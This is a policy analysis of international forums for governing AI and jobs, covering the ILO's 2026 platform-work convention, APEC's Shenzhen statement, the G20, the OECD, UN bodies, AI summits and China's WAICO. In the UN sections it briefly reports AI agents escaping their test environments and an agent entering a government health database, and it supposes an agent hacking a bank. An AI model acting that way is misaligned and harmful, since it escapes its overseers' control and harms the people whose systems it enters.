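Offshored services are the exception. The Philippines has well over a million people in call centres and other outsourced office work, much of it for American companies. If those companies switch to AI, Filipino workers lose their jobs and the companies keep the savings. Philippine law can bind the local contractor, but not the American company that ended the contract. To protect these workers, a standard would need signatures from the countries where the client companies are based, above all the United States. China's signature would add much less, because relatively little of this work is for Chinese companies.

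Taxing the gains would depend more on the United States and China. The $2.6 million the company spends on AI used to go to wages and may now go to a developer in California or Hangzhou. Other governments can tax local sales of AI services, but the Trump administration has threatened tariffs on countries that tax American digital companies this way.

### Should labour policy stay national?

One argument for leaving labour policy to individual countries is that they protect workers in different ways. Denmark lets employers dismiss workers fairly easily but supports those who lose their jobs well, while China restricts dismissal and pays low unemployment benefits. A common dismissal rule could damage either system, and a poor country where most people work without a formal contract could not afford Denmark's benefits.

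The evidence is also too unsettled to support one rule for all governments. New York's question about AI produced no useful data in its first year. California will ask which tasks the AI takes over, which may work better, and other governments can wait for the results. An international text would have taken longer to write and much longer to correct.

Unions reply that multinationals operate in many countries while workers can usually bargain in only one. A union in Manila, for example, can do little at home about a decision a foreign head office has already made. In 2017 UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions, called for a global body on AI at work and asked that companies share AI's benefits and that displaced workers get support. American unions have pursued the same aims at home, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both of the state's bills.

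Developing countries share the worry about offshored jobs but have often distrusted international labour rules. At the World Trade Organization's 1996 conference in Singapore, many resisted linking labour standards to trade because they feared rich countries would use the standards to keep out their exports. In talks on AI, they have mostly asked for technology, training and money. A rule that made American companies keep support jobs at home would confirm their old fear, even if its drafters called it protection against AI.

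The national view is right about dismissal law and benefit levels, but it does not help the 40 Filipinos in the example. A narrow rule could help them without harmonising labour law. It would require companies that end or sharply cut a foreign service contract because of AI to give the contractor the same notice they owe their own staff, and to include the contractor's affected jobs in their public count. The United States or the EU could each adopt this rule on its own for companies based there.

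## The ILO, APEC, the G20 and the OECD as forums for employment standards

The ILO can write binding labour rules, but the United States voted against its latest one. The United States and China both accepted a statement on technology and employment at the APEC summit in November 2026, though it commits neither to anything measurable. The other two possible forums are the G20, a group of large economies, and the OECD, which China has not joined.

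| | ILO | APEC | G20 | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits in it | 187 states, each with government, employer and worker delegates | 21 Pacific Rim economies | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Nearly 40 mostly wealthy countries |
| How it decides | Two-thirds vote for a convention | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus, as a rule |
| Whether its texts bind | Conventions bind the states that ratify them | No | No | Its AI Principles do not |
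| Follow-up | Regular national reports, which independent jurists examine | A yearly report by officials | Varies with the presidency | Data, reviews and a complaints procedure for multinationals |
| The two powers | Both are members | Both are members | Both are members | Only the United States |

### How the ILO makes a rule

Each country sends at least four delegates to the ILO's annual conference in Geneva: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. They speak and vote independently, according to a paper from the New Zealand Parliament, so an American union delegate can vote against the American government.

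A convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass. If every delegate voted, employers would have a quarter of the votes and would need the support of about one government in six to block a convention. The US and Chinese governments together have four of about 750 votes, so neither has a veto.

A country can vote for a convention without being bound by it. Within a year, or 18 months in exceptional cases, each government must submit the convention to its legislature or whichever body can ratify it, but the government need not recommend ratification. Countries that ratify report regularly on their laws and practice, and a committee of independent jurists examines the reports. Unions and employers' groups can lodge complaints. The ILO cannot impose fines, and its strongest power, under Article 33 of its constitution, is to recommend action against a country that ignores a commission of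 inquiry. Myanmar was on the 2025 conference's agenda under that article.

The ILO's Termination of Employment Convention of 1982 would already apply to many AI layoffs, because it covers layoffs for economic, technological or structural reasons. Employers planning such layoffs must inform workers' representatives in good time, consult them on how to avoid or soften the layoffs, and notify the authorities. The American company in the earlier example would have had to do all of this when it replaced its support staff if the United States had ratified the convention. Only about 35 countries have, and neither the United States nor China is among them. The ILO could easily adopt a new convention on AI and jobs that most countries, including these two, then fail to ratify.

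### The 2026 convention on platform work

Platform work is work people get through an app or website, such as food delivery, taxi driving or labelling data for AI developers. The ILO's governing body put it on the conference agenda in 2023, and delegates negotiated in 2025 and 2026.

In the first round, the United States and China both opposed a convention with an accompanying recommendation, as did Britain, Japan, India and the employers' group, according to *Multi Polarity Underpins the ILC Meeting*, an article in the Indian communist weekly People's Democracy. They lost that vote. A year later, China voted for the finished convention and the United States voted against it. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the 12 June vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions.

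New Zealand was the only other government to vote against, according to the NZCTU, the country's trade union federation. Two governments have at most four votes, so at least four of the eight votes against came from other delegates, presumably employers. Few employers, then, voted no, even though their group had opposed a convention the year before.

Convention No. 193 has fairly detailed rules on management by algorithm. Platforms must tell workers in advance that automated systems monitor their work and help make decisions, and how those systems affect access to jobs. If a platform's software suspends a delivery rider's account, for example, the rider can ask for a written explanation and a review with "appropriate human involvement". Workers have the same right after other significant automated decisions that harm them, including a refusal to pay.

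This is weaker than California's new rule on automated dismissals, which doesn't rely on the worker to ask for a human check, because under the convention the rider has to request the review, probably after losing some income. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each case could also count as "appropriate" involvement. Delegates had meant to adopt a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance, which would have been the obvious place to address this, but Human Rights Watch reports that they ran out of time.

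Some of the convention's protections, including the right to organise, safe working conditions and a ban on discrimination, apply to all platform workers. Others depend on whether the worker counts as an employee. For example, employees must receive at least the applicable minimum wage, while governments need only consider one for the self-employed. Governments must therefore take steps to ensure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they work and are paid.

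*Workers' rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026), by the global union federation IndustriALL, calls the convention a precedent for the wider debate on AI and work. That is right for management by algorithm, but the convention leaves out most workplaces because it covers only platforms. *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), an analysis by labour law scholars, says the convention defines a platform as an entity that organises or facilitates work through digital technologies and automated decision-making systems. A bank that uses software to rate its own clerks would not normally meet that definition.

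The convention is a poor precedent for standards on job displacement. Its rules on algorithms protect drivers from unexplained suspension, but they do not seem to stop a taxi platform from replacing all its drivers with driverless cars.

### How the two powers treat ILO conventions

The American vote fits a long pattern. When Congress authorised ILO membership in 1934, it stipulated that the organisation's proposals would be no more than "recommendations for its consideration", according to the Heritage Foundation's *International Labor Organization*. The United States was outside the ILO from 1977 to 1980. It has ratified just 14 conventions, and its policy is to ratify one only if American law already complies. An ILO convention is therefore very unlikely to change what an American employer does at home.

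China has ratified about twice as many ILO conventions as the United States, but neither has ratified the two main conventions on the freedom to form unions and to bargain collectively. Human Rights Watch's *Gig Workers in China Need More Than Promises* (2026) cites an estimate that 320 million people in China depend on flexible, task-based work. They cannot form independent unions, and organisers can go to prison. Hong Kong Labour Rights Monitor's *China Backs Landmark ILO Gig Work Convention While Continuing Crackdown* reports that the authorities have kept prosecuting delivery riders who organise. The ban on independent unions also weakens the ILO's three-sided structure, because China's worker delegate comes from the official union federation.

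China's vote still has some value. In April its government promised gig workers better pay, rest and social security. The rules on algorithms fit that programme well, but the right to organise does not. Beijing will probably be slow to ratify, because ratification would make it answerable to the ILO's jurists on both.

### APEC's statement in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, APEC's leaders adopted a statement on technology and employment, according to Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). APEC's commitments are voluntary, so the statement is soft law.

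In the English text, which the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone (2026) reproduces, the leaders wrote, "We will protect the rights of workers." The wording is firm, but they did not say which rights. An American official can read the sentence as referring to existing US law, and a Chinese official can read it without thinking of independent unions.

In a longer passage on skills, leaders promised to "endeavor" to expand digital access and to scale up training, including retraining and vocational courses that respond to changes in the labour market. They also encouraged employment services to use technology to match people with vacancies. They did not say how many people should receive training, who should pay for it or whether it should lead to a job, so a government could claim to have kept the promise by offering a single online course.

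The leaders assumed that wider use of technology would create good jobs. They promised a "market-oriented and innovation-driven" environment, help for small businesses, and more technology in sectors such as energy, farming, education and healthcare. They mentioned "workforce transitions" but not layoffs or unemployment, and set no targets or deadlines. AI appears only once in the text, in the title of an earlier APEC initiative for 2026–2030. Elsewhere the leaders wrote of "digital and emerging technologies".

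The Chinese version of the APEC statement is firmer than the English. In Xinhua's Chinese text, leaders say that they *will* use technology, rather than "strive to harness" it. The promise on rights becomes one to *strengthen* the protection of workers' rights, which implies that current protection falls short. The Chinese also replaces "quality job creation" with "high-quality and full employment", a phrase that the English uses only once. APEC works in English, so American negotiators accepted the weaker version. Chinese readers will see a statement that sounds more like their own government's programme.

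### From Nanjing to Shenzhen

The Chinese labour ministry had already used that phrase in July, when it listed "high-quality and sufficient employment" as a topic, as Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting on human resources to be held in September* (2026) reported. State Councilor Shen Yiqin used nearly the same words when opening the labour ministers' meeting in Nanjing on 21 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese state councilor calls for joint efforts to advance human resources development* (2026). Another passage, on moving people from the informal to "the formal and global economies", echoes the title of a roadmap that APEC adopted under Peru in 2024.

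The word "AI", by contrast, became less prominent. APEC's digital and AI ministers had included it in the name of their July meeting. In Nanjing, the labour ministers adopted an annex on how AI can support employment, which a Chinese deputy minister called the first AI-focused text in APEC's work on human resources (华侨网, *促进人工智能安全可靠且富有韧性，APEC人力资源开发部长会达成意向*, 2026). APEC's headline was "APEC Ministers Target Jobs, Skills and Worker Protection as AI Reshapes Work" (APEC, 2026). The leaders' text on the same subject, two months later, barely mentioned AI.

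A Chinese official's summary of the Nanjing conclusions, reported by 张 (2026), in *APEC人力资源开发部长会*, shows what else became vaguer.

| Subject | Labour ministers, September | Leaders, November |
|---|---|---|
| New jobs | Add occupations that AI creates to official job classifications, and set skill standards for them | Promote "quality job creation" |
| Workers changing jobs | Track closely what AI changes, and guide the people affected | Retrain people for what the labour market needs |
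| Working conditions | Use AI to take over dangerous jobs and lighten workloads | Use technology to improve conditions and safety |
| Employment services | Use AI to identify training needs, including those of disabled people | Use technology, "where appropriate", to match people with vacancies |

The loss of the second item matters most, because an agreement to track the changes AI causes could have led to common figures on job displacement. Officials can still work from the ministers' annex, but the leaders did not endorse it.

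Nobody has explained the change of vocabulary. It may be ordinary drafting, since leaders' statements tend to be broader than ministers'. Or Washington and Beijing may no longer have agreed on a name, as Trump had been calling the technology "super intelligence" since September. "Digital and emerging technologies" avoids that argument and any suggestion that APEC is regulating AI, which Trump told the other leaders he opposed.

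APEC's human resources working group is responsible for follow-up and is to cooperate with APEC's business advisory council where appropriate. The statement gives unions no comparable role. Senior officials will include progress in their yearly report on economic and technical cooperation. Because there is no baseline or target, that report could list workshops and pilot projects every year without showing whether displaced workers found jobs.

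APEC can make exact commitments when its members want to, so leaving numbers out in Shenzhen was a choice. In 2012 its leaders agreed on a list of 54 environmental goods, such as solar panels and wind turbines, and promised to cut tariffs on them to 5% or less by the end of 2015. That commitment was also voluntary, and both the United States and China took part.

### The G20 under American leadership

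The G20 has no permanent staff, and the country that holds the yearly presidency largely sets the agenda. This makes it an unreliable forum for long-term work on labour, but its members have sometimes agreed on numerical targets. In 2014 they pledged to cut the gap between men's and women's participation in the workforce by a quarter by 2025, and the ILO and OECD tracked their progress.

The United States and China have also agreed on better wording about AI than APEC's. In 2019 they joined the rest of the G20 in welcoming AI principles taken from the OECD's. One principle calls on governments to ensure a fair transition for workers, with training and "support for those affected by displacement". In 2026 both governments accepted a statement on technology and employment that doesn't mention displacement.

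The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025, just after boycotting the Johannesburg summit, and did not invite South Africa to the meetings it hosted. Its three themes are cutting regulation, securing energy supplies and promoting new technology. AI fits under the third as a source of growth, but employment is not a theme. Some of the year's meetings ended without a joint communiqué, which would have needed every member's agreement.

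The leaders' summit in Miami had not taken place by early December. Everyone there could easily accept a sentence on AI skills, but anything on layoffs or sharing the gains from AI would go against the presidency's main theme of less regulation.

### What the OECD can do without China

The OECD is good at finding out what employers do. In 2024 it surveyed more than 6,000 managers in the United States, Japan and four European countries about software that assigns, monitors or rates staff. About 90% of the American companies used at least one such tool, compared with about 40% in Japan. No Chinese companies took part. Much of the OECD's comparative work on AI and jobs also lacks Chinese data, and China currently has no payroll study of its own to fill the gap.

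The OECD also has guidelines for multinational companies that bear on the example of the support company. The United States and the other governments that adhere to them expect companies to give workers' representatives reasonable notice of changes with major effects on employment. A union that thinks a company has ignored this can complain to a national contact point, a government office that offers mediation. But the company can decline to take part, and the duty of notice covers only its own employees, so the 40 people who lost their jobs at the Philippine contractor would have at best an indirect claim.

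China has not adhered to the guidelines, so a Chinese multinational that replaces staff abroad faces no complaint under them at home. China has also not adhered directly to the OECD's AI Principles. It could adhere to either without joining the OECD, as several non-members have, but it has little reason to do so while it promotes the UN and its own new organisation as the places to write rules.

### Dividing the work

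The best place to start on measurement is the ILO's International Conference of Labour Statisticians. Every five years, government statisticians meet there to adopt the definitions of employment and unemployment that most countries use, and that the United States and China roughly follow. At the next meeting, in 2028, they could agree on a list of occupations exposed to AI, based on the ILO's existing index, and on the age groups to report. Each government would then publish employment totals for those occupations and age groups, and China would not have to open its payroll records to anyone. The OECD could test the method among its members first.

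Australia's skills minister told the Nanjing meeting that the country is working on plans for a single classification of skills and for mapping equivalent jobs across countries (*Yangtse Evening Post*, 2026). This would help because a "clerk" in one country's figures may be a different job from a "clerk" in another's.

Employment rules belong at the ILO, because it is the only one of the four forums that can make them binding and gives workers a vote. But the ILO is slow. Its convention on platform work took three years from reaching the agenda to adoption, so one on AI and layoffs that reached the agenda in 2027 might be ready around 2030, and countries would still have to ratify it. Updating the 1982 duties of notice and consultation would be quicker than drafting new ones. American refusal to take part would matter less for employment rules than it does for rules on frontier models.

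Foreign service contracts are the exception, and APEC has an advantage in dealing with them. Its members include the United States, whose companies end the contracts, and the Philippines, whose workers lose the jobs, as well as China. India, the other large supplier of outsourced office work, is in the G20 but not APEC, and the Philippines is not in the G20.

APEC could not require an American company to warn its contractor in Manila, but its members could promise to encourage such warnings and to count the jobs affected. Vietnam hosts APEC in 2027 and could ask for those figures in the first yearly report on the Shenzhen statement. Because APEC decides by consensus, the United States could refuse, but it would be objecting to a request for information rather than to a regulation.

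## The United Nations route

The UN can write an AI standard without the consent of the United States or China, but it cannot make either country follow one. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto, but the assembly's resolutions on AI are not legally binding. The Security Council can impose legal duties on every member, but the United States and China are among the five countries that can veto its resolutions.

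### The resolutions of 2024

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build up their AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. The Assembly adopted both without a vote.

| | American resolution | Chinese resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Safe AI that helps countries develop | Closing the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it |
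| Main requests | Test systems and reduce risks before deployment, and avoid systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Share technology and training, and keep the business environment open and non-discriminatory |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

Each power could accept the other's text because neither text required it to give anything up. Washington could describe its chip controls as a security measure and therefore not discriminatory, and Beijing could say that its content rules already made AI safe. The adoption of both texts without a vote showed that the two governments would accept the same general language, but not that either would delay a model or share a chip because of it.

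Consensus was also a poor guide to how states later behaved. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel and a dialogue among governments, again without a vote. Six months later the United States told the Assembly that both were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Donald Trump was president on both occasions, so a change of government does not explain the difference.

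### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It reviews existing research and issues a report every year, but it does no testing of its own and does not cover military AI. More than 2,600 people applied. According to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, then proposed 40 people, two of them from the United States.

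The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote. The United States insisted on one in February 2026 and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian expert, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. Another 72 members cast no vote, so the result is clearer evidence of the United States' isolation than of other countries' interest in the panel.

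The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first report, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), in three months. It covers seven areas, from AI science to human rights. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) highlights the panel's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policies because they feared this would politicise the evidence.

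That restraint probably helps the panel survive, but it leaves others to decide what to do about the findings. The panel also depends on what developers choose to publish. A September brief described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments in July. That was fast for a UN body, but the victims already knew about the incident by then.

### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a looser mandate, which is to discuss cooperation and share best practices, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. It cannot negotiate a text. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

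The main product was a summary by the two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. A chairs' summary needs no one's approval, so it gives the chairs' own interpretation of the discussion. They saw agreement that AI has both promise and risks, and that countries remain unequal in computing power, data and skills. More than 1,500 written submissions beforehand had shown a sharper division. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

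Governments also disagree about the purpose of AI safety. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars compared the national statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The statements by Japan and by the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The scholars think universal access to AI is the only theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. If they are right, the UN's first practical agreement on AI will focus on access to the technology, with risk secondary.

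The second session is set for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. The Assembly has not authorised a third, although the panel's members will serve until 2029.

### Employment

Neither body has done much about jobs. The panel's report has a chapter on economic implications and lists labour-market disruption as a risk, but the briefs the panel has published or announced cover escaped agents, capacity-building, the environment, child safety and how well governance tools work. In Geneva, a session on AI's opportunities and implications covered economic effects in general. Civil society groups wanted more, and the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* asks governments to treat labour impacts as a core governance issue.

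Rules on layoffs belong with the ILO. Within its mandate, the panel could usefully review the conflicting American and Danish studies of young workers and identify what data would settle the disagreement. Governments that distrust American research might more readily accept the answer from a panel whose 40 members they had voted for.

### Guterres in Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which Xinhua's Chinese service says drew more than 250 delegates from governments, companies, safety institutes and civil society. Guterres made two requests of governments at the summit. On the summit's behalf, he asked them to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risk, according to the UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). Speaking for himself, he asked them to "develop within the next year" such a framework, with independent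 oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A government could satisfy the first request by holding one meeting, whereas the second sets a deadline of late November 2027.

The framework would include:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
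- help for countries that cannot do these things alone

Most of this already exists somewhere in voluntary form. The new and difficult part is independent oversight, because someone outside both the company and its government would have to see the model. There is no mention of what happens to a developer that fails.

The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, focuses more on funding. It urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, a description that could cover many different measures.

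When an interviewer asked whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to a company's models in an emergency, Mottley said it should be a condition of sale. A small country could write that into a contract without a treaty. The switch would help if a model that runs a Barbadian hospital's bookings malfunctioned. It would not help if a company's agent hacked a bank in Barbados from abroad, which the interviewer also asked about, because the agent would not be using Barbados's access. Mottley agreed that the company should pay for the damage in that case, but a Barbadian court would struggle to collect from a developer with no assets there.

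The next day Guterres took his case to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also called for humans alone to decide on the use of nuclear weapons and for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A week earlier in Geneva, about 100 countries had tried and failed to open such negotiations, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The Geneva forum works by consensus, and governments have been discussing the subject there since 2014.

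### Could the UN meet the deadline?

Guterres can't start negotiations himself, and he leaves office at the end of December. His successor needs the Security Council's approval, and the United States and China can each veto a candidate, so the candidates have little reason to campaign on a plan that Washington rejects.

| Step | What it involves | How long it took elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The Assembly votes to open talks and decides who runs them | 11 months from the promise to create the panel and Dialogue to the resolution that created them |
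| Negotiating text | A chair or a group of states writes a draft, and the others amend it | About two and a half years of sessions for the UN's cybercrime treaty |
| Vote | A majority adopts the text, or two-thirds if the Assembly treats it as an important question | 10 months from the superpowers' joint draft to the Assembly's approval of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Ratification | Enough states formally accept a treaty. A declaration skips this step | Nearly two years for the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
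| Oversight body | States agree on its powers, budget and staff | Three and a half years from the proposal for the IAEA to its creation |

A treaty with inspectors by November 2027 is close to impossible. The one fast negotiation in the table began with identical American and Soviet drafts, after years of earlier talks, and there is no sign of an equivalent draft on AI.

A declaration is feasible. The Assembly could open talks early in 2027, discuss a draft at the May session of the Dialogue, and vote in the autumn. The United States could object and be outvoted, as it was over the panel. The declaration might define a serious incident and list what developers should disclose about their tests. For oversight, the Assembly could ask the panel to report each year on which developers had complied, using only public information. The report would identify any company that had published nothing,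 which would be mildly embarrassing but would not reduce its sales. Drezner would call the declaration a sham standard if the United States and China ignored it, but its definitions could still help a government draft its own law.

### Why bother with the UN?

The UN's main advantage is that almost every country belongs to it. Guterres said 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Many of them will be affected by rules they did not help write and accidents they did not cause. Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health database, but it at least belongs to the network of testing institutes, which most countries do not.

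There is also a technical case for involving more countries. AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to the panel's November brief. The testing network's exercise in ten languages suggested the same. A laboratory in London or San Francisco is unlikely to notice if a model gives dangerous medical advice in Bajan, so countries where such languages are spoken can contribute knowledge that the frontier developers lack. And if a rule one day needs the support of every country able to build a dangerous model, countries that helped write it will be easier to recruit.

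But the UN is slow. The panel wrote its report in three months, but the Assembly had taken 17 months to appoint its members. By the panel's estimate, the capacity of AI agents would have doubled at least twice in that time. Slowness is a bigger problem for danger thresholds, which go out of date with each new model, than for definitions and reporting forms.

The UN also lacks expertise. Guterres said that institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for the shift of power to a few companies. The panel brings in scientists, but they are part-time advisers without access to unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute knows more about testing a frontier model than anybody on the UN's staff. But the UN need not run the tests itself. It could adopt methods that others have developed, provided developing countries had a chance to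 question them first.

The most serious objection to the United Nations route is that great powers refuse to accept it. In September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios of the White House warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese service reports that Russia told the same meeting that each state should set its own controls.

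China looks like the exception because it keeps calling the UN the "main channel", but its support has not been tested. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in November that countries should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and erecting technological barriers. He was asking for access to technology, and nothing in his remarks suggests that Beijing would admit UN inspectors to a Chinese data centre. As long as Washington is opposed, China can support the UN without having to decide whether to let inspectors in.

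An initial US refusal may not last, though. In 2019 the United States voted against opening talks on a cybercrime treaty, which Russia had proposed. It then took part in the negotiations for years, because staying out would have let Russia and China shape the text. It joined the consensus that adopted the treaty in 2024, but did not sign when the treaty opened for signature the following year. The United States might well join AI talks for the same reason and then decline to sign the resulting agreement.

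The General Assembly's lack of enforcement is a weakness, but the Security Council has a little-used alternative. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Resolution 1540 passed seven months after the American president proposed the idea and needed no ratification. A resolution like it could require every state to secure the weights of models that can help build biological weapons. The protocol that Scott Bessent announced in May had a similar aim.

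Resolution 1540 also shows the limits of the method. Many countries resented 15 governments making law for everyone else, some were slow to comply, and the follow-up committee relies largely on states' reports about themselves. For an AI rule, the United States and China would have to agree first, and they would have to specify how it applies to open-weight models, which include most of the best Chinese models. If they did agree, a Council resolution would be the quickest way to extend the rule to everyone else. The Council's new informal expert group on technology, which first met on 18 November, would be one place to discuss it.

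### A nuclear or an aviation agency for AI

Some people want a permanent UN agency for AI. A UN advisory body considered the idea in 2024 and decided not to recommend one at that stage, but said a stronger institution might become necessary if risks grew more serious.

The IAEA inspects states that have signed agreements to let it in. Its inspectors count nuclear material, and its board can refer a state that cheats to the Security Council. An AI version would count chips and check declared training runs, which would suit a cap on training. It would share the general difficulties of the nuclear comparison and also face a problem of timing. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the treaty that gave its inspectors most of their work took effect only in 1970. Governments could found an AI inspectorate next year and have nothing for it to inspect, because no country has accepted a limit.

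The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote of its council, and a country that can't meet a standard must say so. National regulators license the airlines, and ICAO audits the regulators rather than inspecting aircraft itself. In 2015 it publicly flagged Thailand's regulator for poor safety oversight. ICAO imposed no penalty, but Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Under this pressure, Thailand overhauled its system, and ICAO removed the flag two years later.

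This is the better model for testing before release. Each government would test or license its own developers' models, and the agency would check whether it did so competently. Developers could gain too, if passing one recognised test meant they didn't have to pass a different one in every market. The United States hosted the 1944 conference that founded ICAO partly because American companies wanted to fly everywhere, and American companies now want to sell AI everywhere.

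An AI agency modeled on the UN's aviation agency would need national regulators to audit, and no US federal body has the power to license frontier models. The agency would also have little leverage over open-weight developers, because countries can turn away an airliner more easily than they can block a file download.

Ryan Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* objects to both models. It argues that a single agency is unlikely to deal well with problems as different as those AI raises, so the UN should update its existing institutions. This is persuasive for most uses of AI. ICAO already knows more about autopilots than a new AI agency would, and the World Health Organization knows more about diagnostic software. Frontier models are harder to fit into this approach because the same model may be used by pilots, doctors and hackers, and no existing agency is responsible for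 it before it reaches them.

The General Assembly could fill part of that gap without a treaty. A majority vote would be enough to set up a small office that collects incident reports and keeps a public register of tests. The office could not compel anyone to send reports, but countries whose systems had been attacked could send them voluntarily, and Australia and Germany already have cases they could report.

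## Summits, blocs and coalitions outside the United Nations

Coalitions without the United States, China or both have organised joint tests, collected safety reports from companies and, in the EU's case, passed enforceable law. American developers have changed some of their procedures as a result. Chinese developers have mostly not taken part, and no coalition is known to have stopped the release of a model.

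### Four AI summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and insisted on inviting China. The United States and China have since signed the same summit declaration only twice.

| Summit | Who signed | US | China | What governments promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | To study the risks of frontier AI together | An international scientific report |
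| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | To work on shared thresholds for severe risks | No shared thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | A fund for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Yes | Yes | Voluntary cooperation to spread AI's benefits | Little that anyone can measure yet |

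Governments made their most demanding promise in Seoul, where ministers aimed to agree by the next summit on thresholds for which test results count as too dangerous. But France, which hosted that summit in Paris, focused it on investment and access, and Vice President JD Vance used it to attack excessive regulation. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's statement. Britain complained that the text said too little about national security and how global governance would work in practice. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments still set their own thresholds.

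The two declarations that the United States and China both signed did not require either country to delay a model. The harder work at Bletchley took place on the second day, when a smaller group without China agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. The network of testing institutes grew out of that group.

The scientific report has had more influence than the declarations. It sorts the risks of AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Participants at a July 2026 meeting, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, noted that these categories now appear in Chinese AI law. This suggests that shared terms can enter a country's law without a treaty. The United States, however, declined to back the report's second edition in February 2026.

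### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Five more, including Vietnam and Iran, signed at a meeting on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC lists 37 members, which do not include India or any member of the G7 or the EU. China's foreign ministry now counts 38 founding members.

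WAICO's Council takes decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and create working groups. Official summaries omit its voting rules, so it is hard to tell how much power Beijing has. If every member has a veto, Brazil could block a Chinese proposal. If a simple majority is enough, China would need 19 other votes out of 38, many of them from countries that depend on it for loans or equipment.

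WAICO is not yet fully operational. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. On 9 November, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO was still being set up, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

WAICO's three priorities are to build AI capacity in developing countries, to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to support the UN. Its aims include safe and trustworthy AI, but none of the priorities involves testing models or limiting their release. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to Caixin Global (2026). If these were divided equally among the other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. That could make a difference to a small regulator in Lesotho or Togo,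 but much less to Indonesia.

Beijing presents WAICO, which any country may join, as a supplement to the UN. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) stresses that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, calls WAICO a response to demands from the Global South to close the digital divide.

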